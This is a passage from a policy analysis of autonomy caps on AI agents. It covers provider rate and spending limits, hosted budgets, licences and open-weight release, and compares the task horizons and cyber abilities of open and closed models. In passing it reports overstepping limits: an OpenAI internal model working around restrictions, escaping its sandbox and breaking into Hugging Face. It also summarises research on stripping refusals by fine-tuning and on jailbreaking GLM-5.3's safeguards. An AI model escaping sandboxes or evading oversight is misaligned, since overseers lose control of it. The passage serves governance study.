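A customer may also buy from more than one provider, and then each provider has a record of only part of the work. Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Chan and colleagues note that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A regulator could do the same for agents, but it would have to compel providers to report, since none can see the others' customers.

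### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) over a short period. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each customer organisation has a per-minute allowance for each model or group of models, and the allowance refills continuously. The table shows the standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 and how many agents could each write 50 tokens a second at the same time without exceeding the output limit.

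| Usage tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Output tokens per minute | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 133 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 333 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 2,000,000 | 666 |

One agent at that pace writes 3,000 tokens a minute, which is less than 1% of the lowest standard allowance. If it sends a request every ten seconds, it uses six of the 4,000 requests it is allowed each minute. It could continue for a year without reaching either limit. The limits for Claude Fable are lower, but the lowest standard tier still has room for 33 such agents at once. Anthropic also doesn't count text cached from earlier requests toward its input limit, and a long-running agent mostly resends cached text.

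When a customer exceeds a rate limit, the API rejects the request and often states how many seconds to wait. OpenAI builds automatic retries into its official software packages, so an agent that reaches the limit will usually pause and carry on. OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic can grow. It advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to increase that by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An agent working at a steady pace won't approach this limit however long it runs, but a customer who starts a thousand agents at once might.

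OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not individual users. It suggests that customers set daily, weekly or monthly limits for their own users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. This makes sense because only the customer can tell its users apart, but it also lets the customer decide whether anyone reviews a heavy user.

### Token and spending ceilings

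A spending limit can stop an agent for longer than a few seconds. When an organisation reaches its monthly limit, Anthropic's API rejects all its requests until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists monthly limits from $100 on the free tier to $200,000 for organisations that had paid at least $1,000. OpenAI also lets customers set their own hard spending limits for an organisation or a single project.

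These ceilings apply to total spending, however long it takes. If output cost $20 per million tokens, one agent writing 50 tokens a second would cost about $86 a day, so a customer on Anthropic's Start tier could leave it running for almost six days before reaching $500. If the same customer used the full output allowance of 400,000 tokens a minute, it would reach $500 in just over an hour. Both estimates leave out the cost of input, which would be considerable for a real agent.

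A daily ceiling on tokens, meant to limit long runs, would be no better. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for 24 hours produces 4.32 million tokens, and so does an online shop's assistant that handles 500 customer chats in a day at 8,640 tokens each. A ceiling of four million would stop the agent after about 22 hours and cut off the shop during its 463rd chat.

Lowering the ceiling makes the problem worse. To imitate a two-hour cap on this agent, the provider would have to set the ceiling at 360,000 tokens a day, enough for the shop to complete only 41 chats. The same ceiling would not hold other agents to two hours. An agent that averaged ten tokens a second, perhaps because it mostly waited for programs to finish, could work for ten hours. An agent in a mode 2.5 times as fast as the original would run out after 48 minutes. If the provider could reliably sort each account's tokens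 by run, it could time the runs directly and would not need the ceiling.

A ceiling works better when the provider hosts the session and can apply it to one run. In *Budgets*, one of Anthropic's worked examples for developers, Avilla (2026) gave an agent on Anthropic's hosted platform a ten-cent budget to write a market report. The agent paused after 11 tool calls, having spent 12 cents because the platform checks the budget only between requests. Its files and conversation stayed intact. When Avilla raised the budget to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. The budget also covers helper agents, so the agent cannot avoid it by delegating.

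This is close to a working autonomy cap, but the customer chooses whether to have one and can raise or remove it at any time. Avilla also describes how the platform can notify a supervising program, which then decides whether to raise the budget, so a pause doesn't have to involve a person. Anthropic could presumably offer the same mechanism with a time limit, since the platform already counts each session's active seconds.

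Anthropic instead limits how much subscribers can use Claude in each five-hour period and each week. Use of its chat product and Claude Code counts toward the same quotas. Anthropic calls the five-hour quota a "session limit", but the quota measures use, and users who have enabled paid credits can continue past it. Anthropic also changes these quotas for commercial reasons. Under its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), subscribers had 50% more weekly use for about two months, which would also have loosened any safety limit based on the weekly quota.

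### Identity checks and terms of use

An identity check limits who can use a model. OpenAI treats model access separately from rate limits, so a customer who has spent enough to reach a higher tier doesn't automatically get every model, and some models have their own access requirements. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits while they build a history, partly to prevent fraud. This serves some of the same purpose as an identity check, since it restricts unknown customers more than established ones.

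Neither customer checks nor agent identifiers limit how long an agent runs. A provider checks customers before giving them access, and a verified customer can still leave an agent unattended for a week. But the check tells the provider which person or company is responsible for an account, so it can ask for an explanation, connect accounts that belong to the same customer, and exclude a customer who breaks the rules. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents carry an identifier with information attached, which could include the user, the agent's goals and the tools it can access. They think riskier activities should require more information.

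Providers can also set conditions on access to their most dangerous capabilities. For example, a provider could offer a model's full ability to find software weaknesses only to verified customers who agree to label their sessions, or only on its own hosted platform, where it can time them. Other customers would get a version that refuses such work. The provider doesn't need to know how long a run has lasted to refuse a dangerous request, because it can judge the request by its content. Refusals would be less useful against the problem OpenAI found in its internal tests, where the steps of a long run looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence.

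Terms of use could also forbid customers to run any agent unattended for more than a set number of hours. Providers can make rules about software they did not write, as Anthropic did when it restricted third-party scaffolds in 2026. A clause on run time would probably influence large companies, whose lawyers read contracts and whose managers can change the settings on every agent they run. To enforce it against anyone else, the provider would need evidence of a breach, and would again have to rely on the requests and the logs.

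### Weighing the limits against their costs

In its own products, a provider can start a clock, stop the agent and keep its work for a person to review, and most users would have no practical way around this other than switching products. Chan and colleagues concentrated on deployers partly because the most capable models were available only through them, and partly because using a deployer can be more convenient than running a system oneself. The first reason weakens as open-weight models improve, but convenience is still a strong one.

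Clear rules are also easy to apply in real time. Chan and colleagues count usage caps among the rules best suited to automatic monitoring, which does not have to store anything, so a provider can time out a hosted session with little more than a clock. They also suggest that a deployer could pause an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for example by making large transactions or running many sub-agents, until the deployer has verified that the user approves. Banks similarly suspend accounts on suspicion of fraud. A provider could set generous timeouts for ordinary work and require early check-ins for verified customers who use the riskiest capabilities.

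Closing an account is the heaviest sanction a provider has. It would hurt a business that has built its products on one company's models much more than it would hurt a casual user, and at Anthropic a new account may start with lower limits.

The provider would have to be fairly sure before it did this, because even a small error rate could produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 API customers, and 500 of them leave agents running past the limit. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 450 customers correctly and 1,990 wrongly, so more than four in five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but any detector would have this problem if breaches are rare. Chan and colleagues say that users could be allowed to request human review when a deployer blocks their agent, and in this example the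 provider's staff might have to handle thousands of appeals. The damage from a mistake also depends on who runs the agent. A provider can pause an agent it hosts and keep its files intact, but the online shop's assistant would stop answering customers.

Privacy is a reason against the more thorough versions of these limits. As agents do more of what people used to do, information about an agent reveals more about its user. Chan and colleagues note that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers, and they worry that governments or deployers could abuse this. They would limit data collection according to the activity's risk. A uniform run-time cap fits that principle poorly, since a provider would have to follow thousands of ordinary overnight jobs to find the few risky ones.

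Providers would also lose business by imposing a short mandatory cap. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* encourages customers to start a task, walk away and make the next decision from their phones. It also encourages them to schedule the agent to return to work by itself, though it tells them not to skip reviews. A company that markets its agent this way has a reason to avoid such a cap, particularly if its competitors have none.

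Some customers want a time limit. A user of the programming tool Cursor reported in a post on its forum, *Hard stop for long-running cloud agents*, that an agent had got stuck waiting for a response and run for a whole weekend. The user asked for a setting that would end any run after a chosen period, such as four or 48 hours. A provider could offer this with little risk to its revenue, because the customer would set the limit and could raise it when a job needed longer.

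## What control remains once a model's weights are public?

A provider can end a session, refuse a request or close an account only because the agent's requests pass through its servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, operators can run the model on their own machines, and the developer receives none of their requests. It can't build a cap into the download, because the weights are a file of numbers and the operator's software controls when and how often they are run. The developer could still publish a scaffold with a timer in it, train the model to stop and ask, or write a limit into the licence, but these work only if the operator cooperates.

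*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) examines which measures in an earlier set of guidelines for the most capable AI models fail once the weights are public. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops the GLM models and publishes model weights. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier guidelines rely on identity checks for users, restrictions on what goes into and comes out of the API, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Like a run-time cap, all of these depend on the developer controlling the interface between the users and the model.

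### What the developer can no longer see

Concordia AI and Z.AI say that a developer who releases weights can't monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explaining that generally nobody has the central position over an open-weight model that an API gives the developer of a closed one.

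If an operator ran the overnight programming job on a downloaded model, the model's developer would not know the job existed. Download counts would not help much. According to Casper and colleagues, people download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, but a single copy can run a thousand agents or may never run at all.

Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers use indirect evidence, such as abuse they observe on comparable models behind an API. A developer that sells access to its own open-weight model could measure how long its customers' agents run and guess that self-hosted agents behave similarly. That might be good enough to estimate how common long runs are, but it would be least reliable for operators who self-host to avoid scrutiny.

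### Timers and trained habits

A timer in the scaffold is the simplest cap and the easiest to remove. Casper and colleagues say that users with access to the weights can trivially disable any safety tool outside the model, which would include a timer. Concordia AI and Z.AI agree about such safeguards but still see some use in them, because they help to prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on. A timer probably has the same benefits. A scaffold with a time limit on by default, unlike Anthropic's and Docker's, would limit run time for many people who had never thought about the question, at least until it interrupted a long job and they turned it off.

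A developer might train a model to pause and consult a person after two hours, since training seems to affect how well a model keeps to a requested time. That habit would at least be included in the published weights. But the model would depend on the operator's software to tell it the time, and the habit would have to survive fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples).

The closest well-studied behaviour is refusal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have tried hard to make that training last. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against modification. They used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each. To ensure the modified models were still useful, they counted only those whose score on a test of general knowledge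 and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance.

Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering, and the undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The strongest of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as the small ones.

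Defences worked better against weak tampering. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against a mild form of tampering, it cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82. This suggests that a trained habit might survive tampering by a casual user but not by a determined one. However, the study tested refusals, and a habit of stopping could be more or less durable.

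Operators could also remove the trained pause by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, and Concordia AI and Z.AI list this among the accident risks of open models. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents could remove its two-hour pause without noticing.

Casper and colleagues find that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but in tests by other researchers the best methods have held for only several hundred. They add that even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. They don't know whether attackers would have serious trouble finding suitable training data.

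The most durable safeguards so far come from leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data for several models of 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

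Filtering training data is unlikely to help with a cap, because it removes knowledge, and stopping is a behaviour. From this and other studies, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Removing the ability to work for a long time would be difficult because no particular set of documents teaches it, and it would take away much of what customers want from an agent. A scaffold that keeps good notes would also make up for some of the loss, much as supplied information did for the biology models.

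Few developers report trying any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned some selection of training data for safety, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering. The researchers acknowledge that developers may do more than they report. But private companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that will only be partly effective.

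### Licence terms

A developer could use a model's licence to prohibit running an agent for more than, say, eight hours without human review. Most popular open-weight models have licences that do not allow for such a rule. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists things that users may not do.

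Adding a usage policy to a permissive licence doesn't reliably restrict what users do with a model. Chae and colleagues argue that the rights in Apache 2.0 are broad enough to often override separate restrictions. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, so a user who never saw the policy may not be bound by it. Open-source licences are also copyright licences, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

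A run-time clause would have a better chance in a custom licence. Meta's Llama licence and DeepSeek's own licence include use restrictions, and Chae and colleagues found custom licences of this type on 17.8% of the models. They want developers to adopt licences written for open-weight models, with standard use policies built in. A company with a legal department would probably take such a clause seriously.

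The developer would still have to find out about a breach. Chae and colleagues say that open-weight developers often lack practical ways to monitor use or detect violations, even where their terms might be enforceable. Breaches of run-time limits are especially hard to detect. If someone posts forbidden images made with a model, other people can see them and complain, but a program that an agent wrote overnight by itself looks the same as one it wrote while somebody watched.

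The clause would also tend to get lost as people adapted the model. Users fine-tune, compress and merge models, then publish the new versions with their own licence information. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face to see whether descendants of models with ethical-use restrictions still showed them. The share that still showed the restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps from the original, so on the fitted curve about a fifth of models would still show them after three steps. Seven steps away, the public evidence was missing or too ambiguous to judge for more than 80% of descendants.

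Licence restrictions can also disappear when people build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of transitions from model to application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive, which suggests that the pressure to be open is stronger than the fear of legal action.

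Xu and colleagues compared ways to restore the missing information. If platforms only required new versions to inherit their parents' terms, enforcement would have to be nearly complete to make much difference, because many family trees contain models with no terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence would help even with moderate enforcement. Honest operators could then find out which rules apply to them, but the declarations would not show how long anyone's agent had run.

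### Why a release is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because it can't reach the copies people have already downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as files, rather than to centrifuges, which governments can find and count.

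A cap needs the same kind of correction. Suppose a developer learned, months after release, that a model often became destructive after four hours of unattended work. The developer could shorten hosted sessions the same day if the model were closed, but if it were open, the developer could publish a warning and an improved version. As Concordia AI and Z.AI point out about fixes in general, these work only if the people who build on the model adopt them. Osogami's rule also assumes that someone can keep the limit in place.

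The developer therefore has to make the important decisions before release. Concordia AI and Z.AI advise developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after modifying it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Under their framework, developers can release green-zone models openly right away, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, its developer can only hope that others, such as the platforms that distribute it, will help. By this logic, a developer who thinks a model is safe only with a cap on how long it runs shouldn't publish its weights.

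Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access, including through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the second stage, Z.AI could have limited sessions on any agent it hosted and studied how the model behaved over long runs, but it lost that power over everyone who later downloaded the weights. None of the ten developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues reported this much caution in 2025, when the documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards the survey looked for. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises that monitoring open models after release is difficult, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release.

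Some technical schemes would let a developer share most of a model while keeping some control over it. In a split deployment, part of the model stays on the developer's server, and the operator's software has to contact that server for every piece of text the model produces. The developer could then count requests, as a provider does. Casper and colleagues also discuss locking a model to approved hardware and running it in encrypted form, but they expect both to be useful only in niche cases. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while even the small research models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise say that nobody has demonstrated cryptographic or hardware controls at the scale of the most capable models. An operator who can't run the whole model independently also doesn't have an open-weight model in the usual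 sense.

### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

Concordia AI and Z.AI say that open release makes misuse and accidents harder to manage. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Osogami and others want to limit autonomous work largely because they fear that agents will escape human control. If open release doesn't add to that danger, finding a way to cap downloaded models is less urgent.

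The best-known cases of 2026 fit their judgement. OpenAI had not published the weights of the model that broke into Hugging Face, or of the one that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. But OpenAI could investigate those cases because it had records of what its agents did. An individual who runs an agent at home may not notice similar behaviour, or may have no reason to report it. The loss of visibility that Concordia AI and Z.AI describe would therefore make evidence on this question scarce whether or not the risk was real. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in open release, so its admissions about lost control are more persuasive than its reassurance on this point.

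Public weights let outside researchers examine a model's internals, check the developer's claims and test the model with the same tools an attacker would use. Researchers could also study how it behaves over a run of several days without asking a provider for access. Organisations can use open models where sensitive data has to stay on their premises or where there is no reliable internet connection, and security teams can adapt them for defence. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

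Local control of data also removes the conflict between privacy and monitoring that providers face. A hospital that runs its own model can keep a full record of every run without sharing it outside, so it could know more about its agents than a provider working under a zero-retention contract.

### Caps that operators want and caps that they don't

Self-hosting is close to ideal for an operator that wants a cap. The operator controls the machine, the scaffold and the agent's passwords, and can cut off all of them when time runs out. It can also put the timer out of the agent's reach, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did in their experiments. This precaution is sensible because OpenAI's internal model worked around restrictions that got in the way of its task. Because nobody else can change a downloaded model, the operator can also keep using the version it has tested. A record of safe eight-hour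 runs is weaker evidence about the next run if a vendor has replaced the model in the meantime.

An organisation such as a bank can still enforce a time limit on agents its own staff start, even if the staff dislike the limit.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, regardless of any vendor's policies. He therefore regards open weights as the most governable arrangement from that government's point of view. His paper is a single-author preprint with some sweeping claims about the AI industry, but this point is hard to dispute. It also means that no vendor could impose a cap on how long that government's agents run.

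An unwilling operator has the same control and can use it to keep the agent running. The cost of running the largest models somewhat limits who can do this. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Such groups are presumably easier to find than a person with one computer. But Concordia AI and Z.AI also warn that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A version without a trained stopping habit could spread the same way. Smaller models need much less hardware, and for people who run them, the main limit on unattended work may be how long the model can keep making progress.

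## How long can open-weight agents work, compared with closed ones?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were about as good as the best closed models had been four to eight months earlier. An operator who downloads a model to escape a provider's limits therefore loses some ability, and the loss seems largest on tasks that take many steps. It is harder to estimate how much longer closed models can work, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the standard record of task horizons, has no entry for an open-weight model after November 2025. The comparison has to start from other tests.

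### Months behind on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

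Individual models' scores are much less certain than these averages suggest. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

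This kind of lag also measures only past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are the time since closed models passed 51. Nobody could know in June how long open models would take to reach 60.

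The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. Its method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

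$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and roughly level with GPT-5.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and developers were unlikely to have trained on two of the nine benchmarks. The model did worse on those two than DeepSeek's figures suggest. An operator who chooses an open-weight model based on its developer's benchmark results may therefore find that it does worse than expected on unfamiliar tasks.

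In July, CAISI repeated the exercise in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the scores are close to what a self-hosting operator could expect. It tested the closed models with their providers' safety filters switched off, to measure their full ability. The table shows percentage scores on four of the tests.

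| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

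All five models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science questions, so those scores don't distinguish them. On PortBench and ExploitBench, which require an agent to write code, run it and correct it many times, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. One explanation is that open-weight models lose track of a task sooner when it has many steps. Another is that CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no developer could prepare for it. ExploitBench is public and the gap there is about as large, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

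Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, whereas CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Short and long cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared short and long tasks more directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro two kinds of test.

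The first kind consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

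For the long tests, AISI built simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, which is 40 times the allowance for a narrow task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

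AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines these two results for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long test, getting less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at cyber tasks.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's average lag grew slightly, from three months to four. These measurements cover different skills and periods, and together they don't support a confident claim that open models are catching up or falling behind.

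AISI warns against using its cyber tests to judge other abilities. It also considers the long tests weaker evidence than the narrow ones, because it has fewer of them. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security knowledge for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for autonomy caps, because an agent that lacks knowledge about one type of server might still be able to work all night on a company's accounts, while one that can't sustain a plan would be limited in almost any long job. AISI adds that its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it did not tune anything for them.

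It also declined to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. An early indication came in July, when CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest publicly available closed model succeeded in six or seven.

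Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, rate it more highly. They compare it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months before, because both models can build complete attacks without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so Barry's figure is probably safer to rely on.

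The comparison with closed models understates what an operator gains by self-hosting for this kind of work, because the tests measured closed models without the blocks that providers place on much of it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Someone with harmful intentions could therefore get an open model to do work that a closed model would often refuse.

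### The missing task horizons

Task horizons would be the most useful measure for this comparison. METR published horizons for several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and, on 19 November, Kimi K2 Thinking. Every model it added between then and May 2026 was closed.

METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. Open-weight models are harder to evaluate because METR keeps its tasks private and so needs a host that runs the model correctly and retains no data. A recent open model's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it performs badly.

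A comment on an online forum puts Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon at 58 minutes under METR's older method. That is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which Anthropic released more than eight months earlier, in February 2025. The commenter knew of no later METR result for a Chinese model. A forum comment is weak evidence for such an important number, but the number is at least plausible. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored below OpenAI's o3, which was almost seven months older, on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, only three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 2.4 times as long.

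The one recent open-weight model with a known time horizon was perhaps eight months behind closed models on long tasks, when Epoch AI's average lag for open models was three months. One model can't establish a pattern, but the result fits those from PortBench and "The Last Ones", where open models also lagged further than their general scores would suggest.

### From months to hours

A lag in months becomes a ratio between task horizons if both kinds of model improve at the same steady rate. Suppose horizons double every $D$ months, and open-weight models follow the path of the closed ones $L$ months later. Then

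$$\frac{H_{\text{closed}}}{H_{\text{open}}} = 2^{L/D}$$

where $H$ is the task horizon. With a doubling time of four months, AISI's range of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 2 to 3.4 times as long. The table shows how far the answer depends on the two assumptions.

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
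| 4 months | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 5.0 times | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 8 months | 6.3 times | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |

If the best closed model had a horizon of 16 hours, for example, and horizons doubled every four months, the best open model's horizon would be between 4 and 8 hours. A model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card would have a shorter one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that such models match the frontier within a year. With a full year's lag, the small model's horizon would be two hours, an eighth of the closed model's.

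To apply these numbers to a cap, we need to convert them into run time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If they are four times faster, a two-hour cap would interrupt an agent only on tasks that take a person more than eight hours. As long as no model can do such tasks reliably, the cap is only a small burden on a careful operator. Once closed models can do them, a customer who obeys the cap has to stop the agent and check its work. Four to eight months later, an operator with a downloaded model could run the same tasks without stopping.

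That delay depends only on the lag, not on whether horizons double every three months or every seven. In the 16-hour example, open models can already handle eight-hour tasks if the lag is four months, and will in three months if it is seven. Models would reach a higher cap later, but open ones would still reach it the same length of time after closed ones.

Providers could use those months to collect evidence about the safety of closed agents' runs before agents of similar ability start running where nobody keeps records. Under Osogami's rule, the permitted length of a run rises only as evidence accumulates that shorter runs are safe. AISI similarly sees the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare. But if the rule needed two years of evidence for each increase, open models would reach each new length long before the rule allowed it.

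The calculation is uncertain, partly because it uses lags from general benchmarks and cyber tests, and the lag in task horizons may be longer. The lag also changes. AISI's estimate fell by at least two months within about a year, and one strong release can shorten the gap in a day. A task horizon is also the length of task that a model completes only half the time. The forum comment that estimates 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking estimates only 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and a business would probably care more about the second number.

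METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so the hours in these examples would be shorter for most office jobs. It also regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the ratio between open and closed models gets harder to check as the closed ones reach a full day of work.

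The speed of the agent is uncertain too. METR doesn't publish exact completion times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. A self-hosted model on modest hardware might need all night for a task that a hosted closed model finishes in an hour, and its operator would then break a two-hour cap.

### Running for a long time and finishing the job

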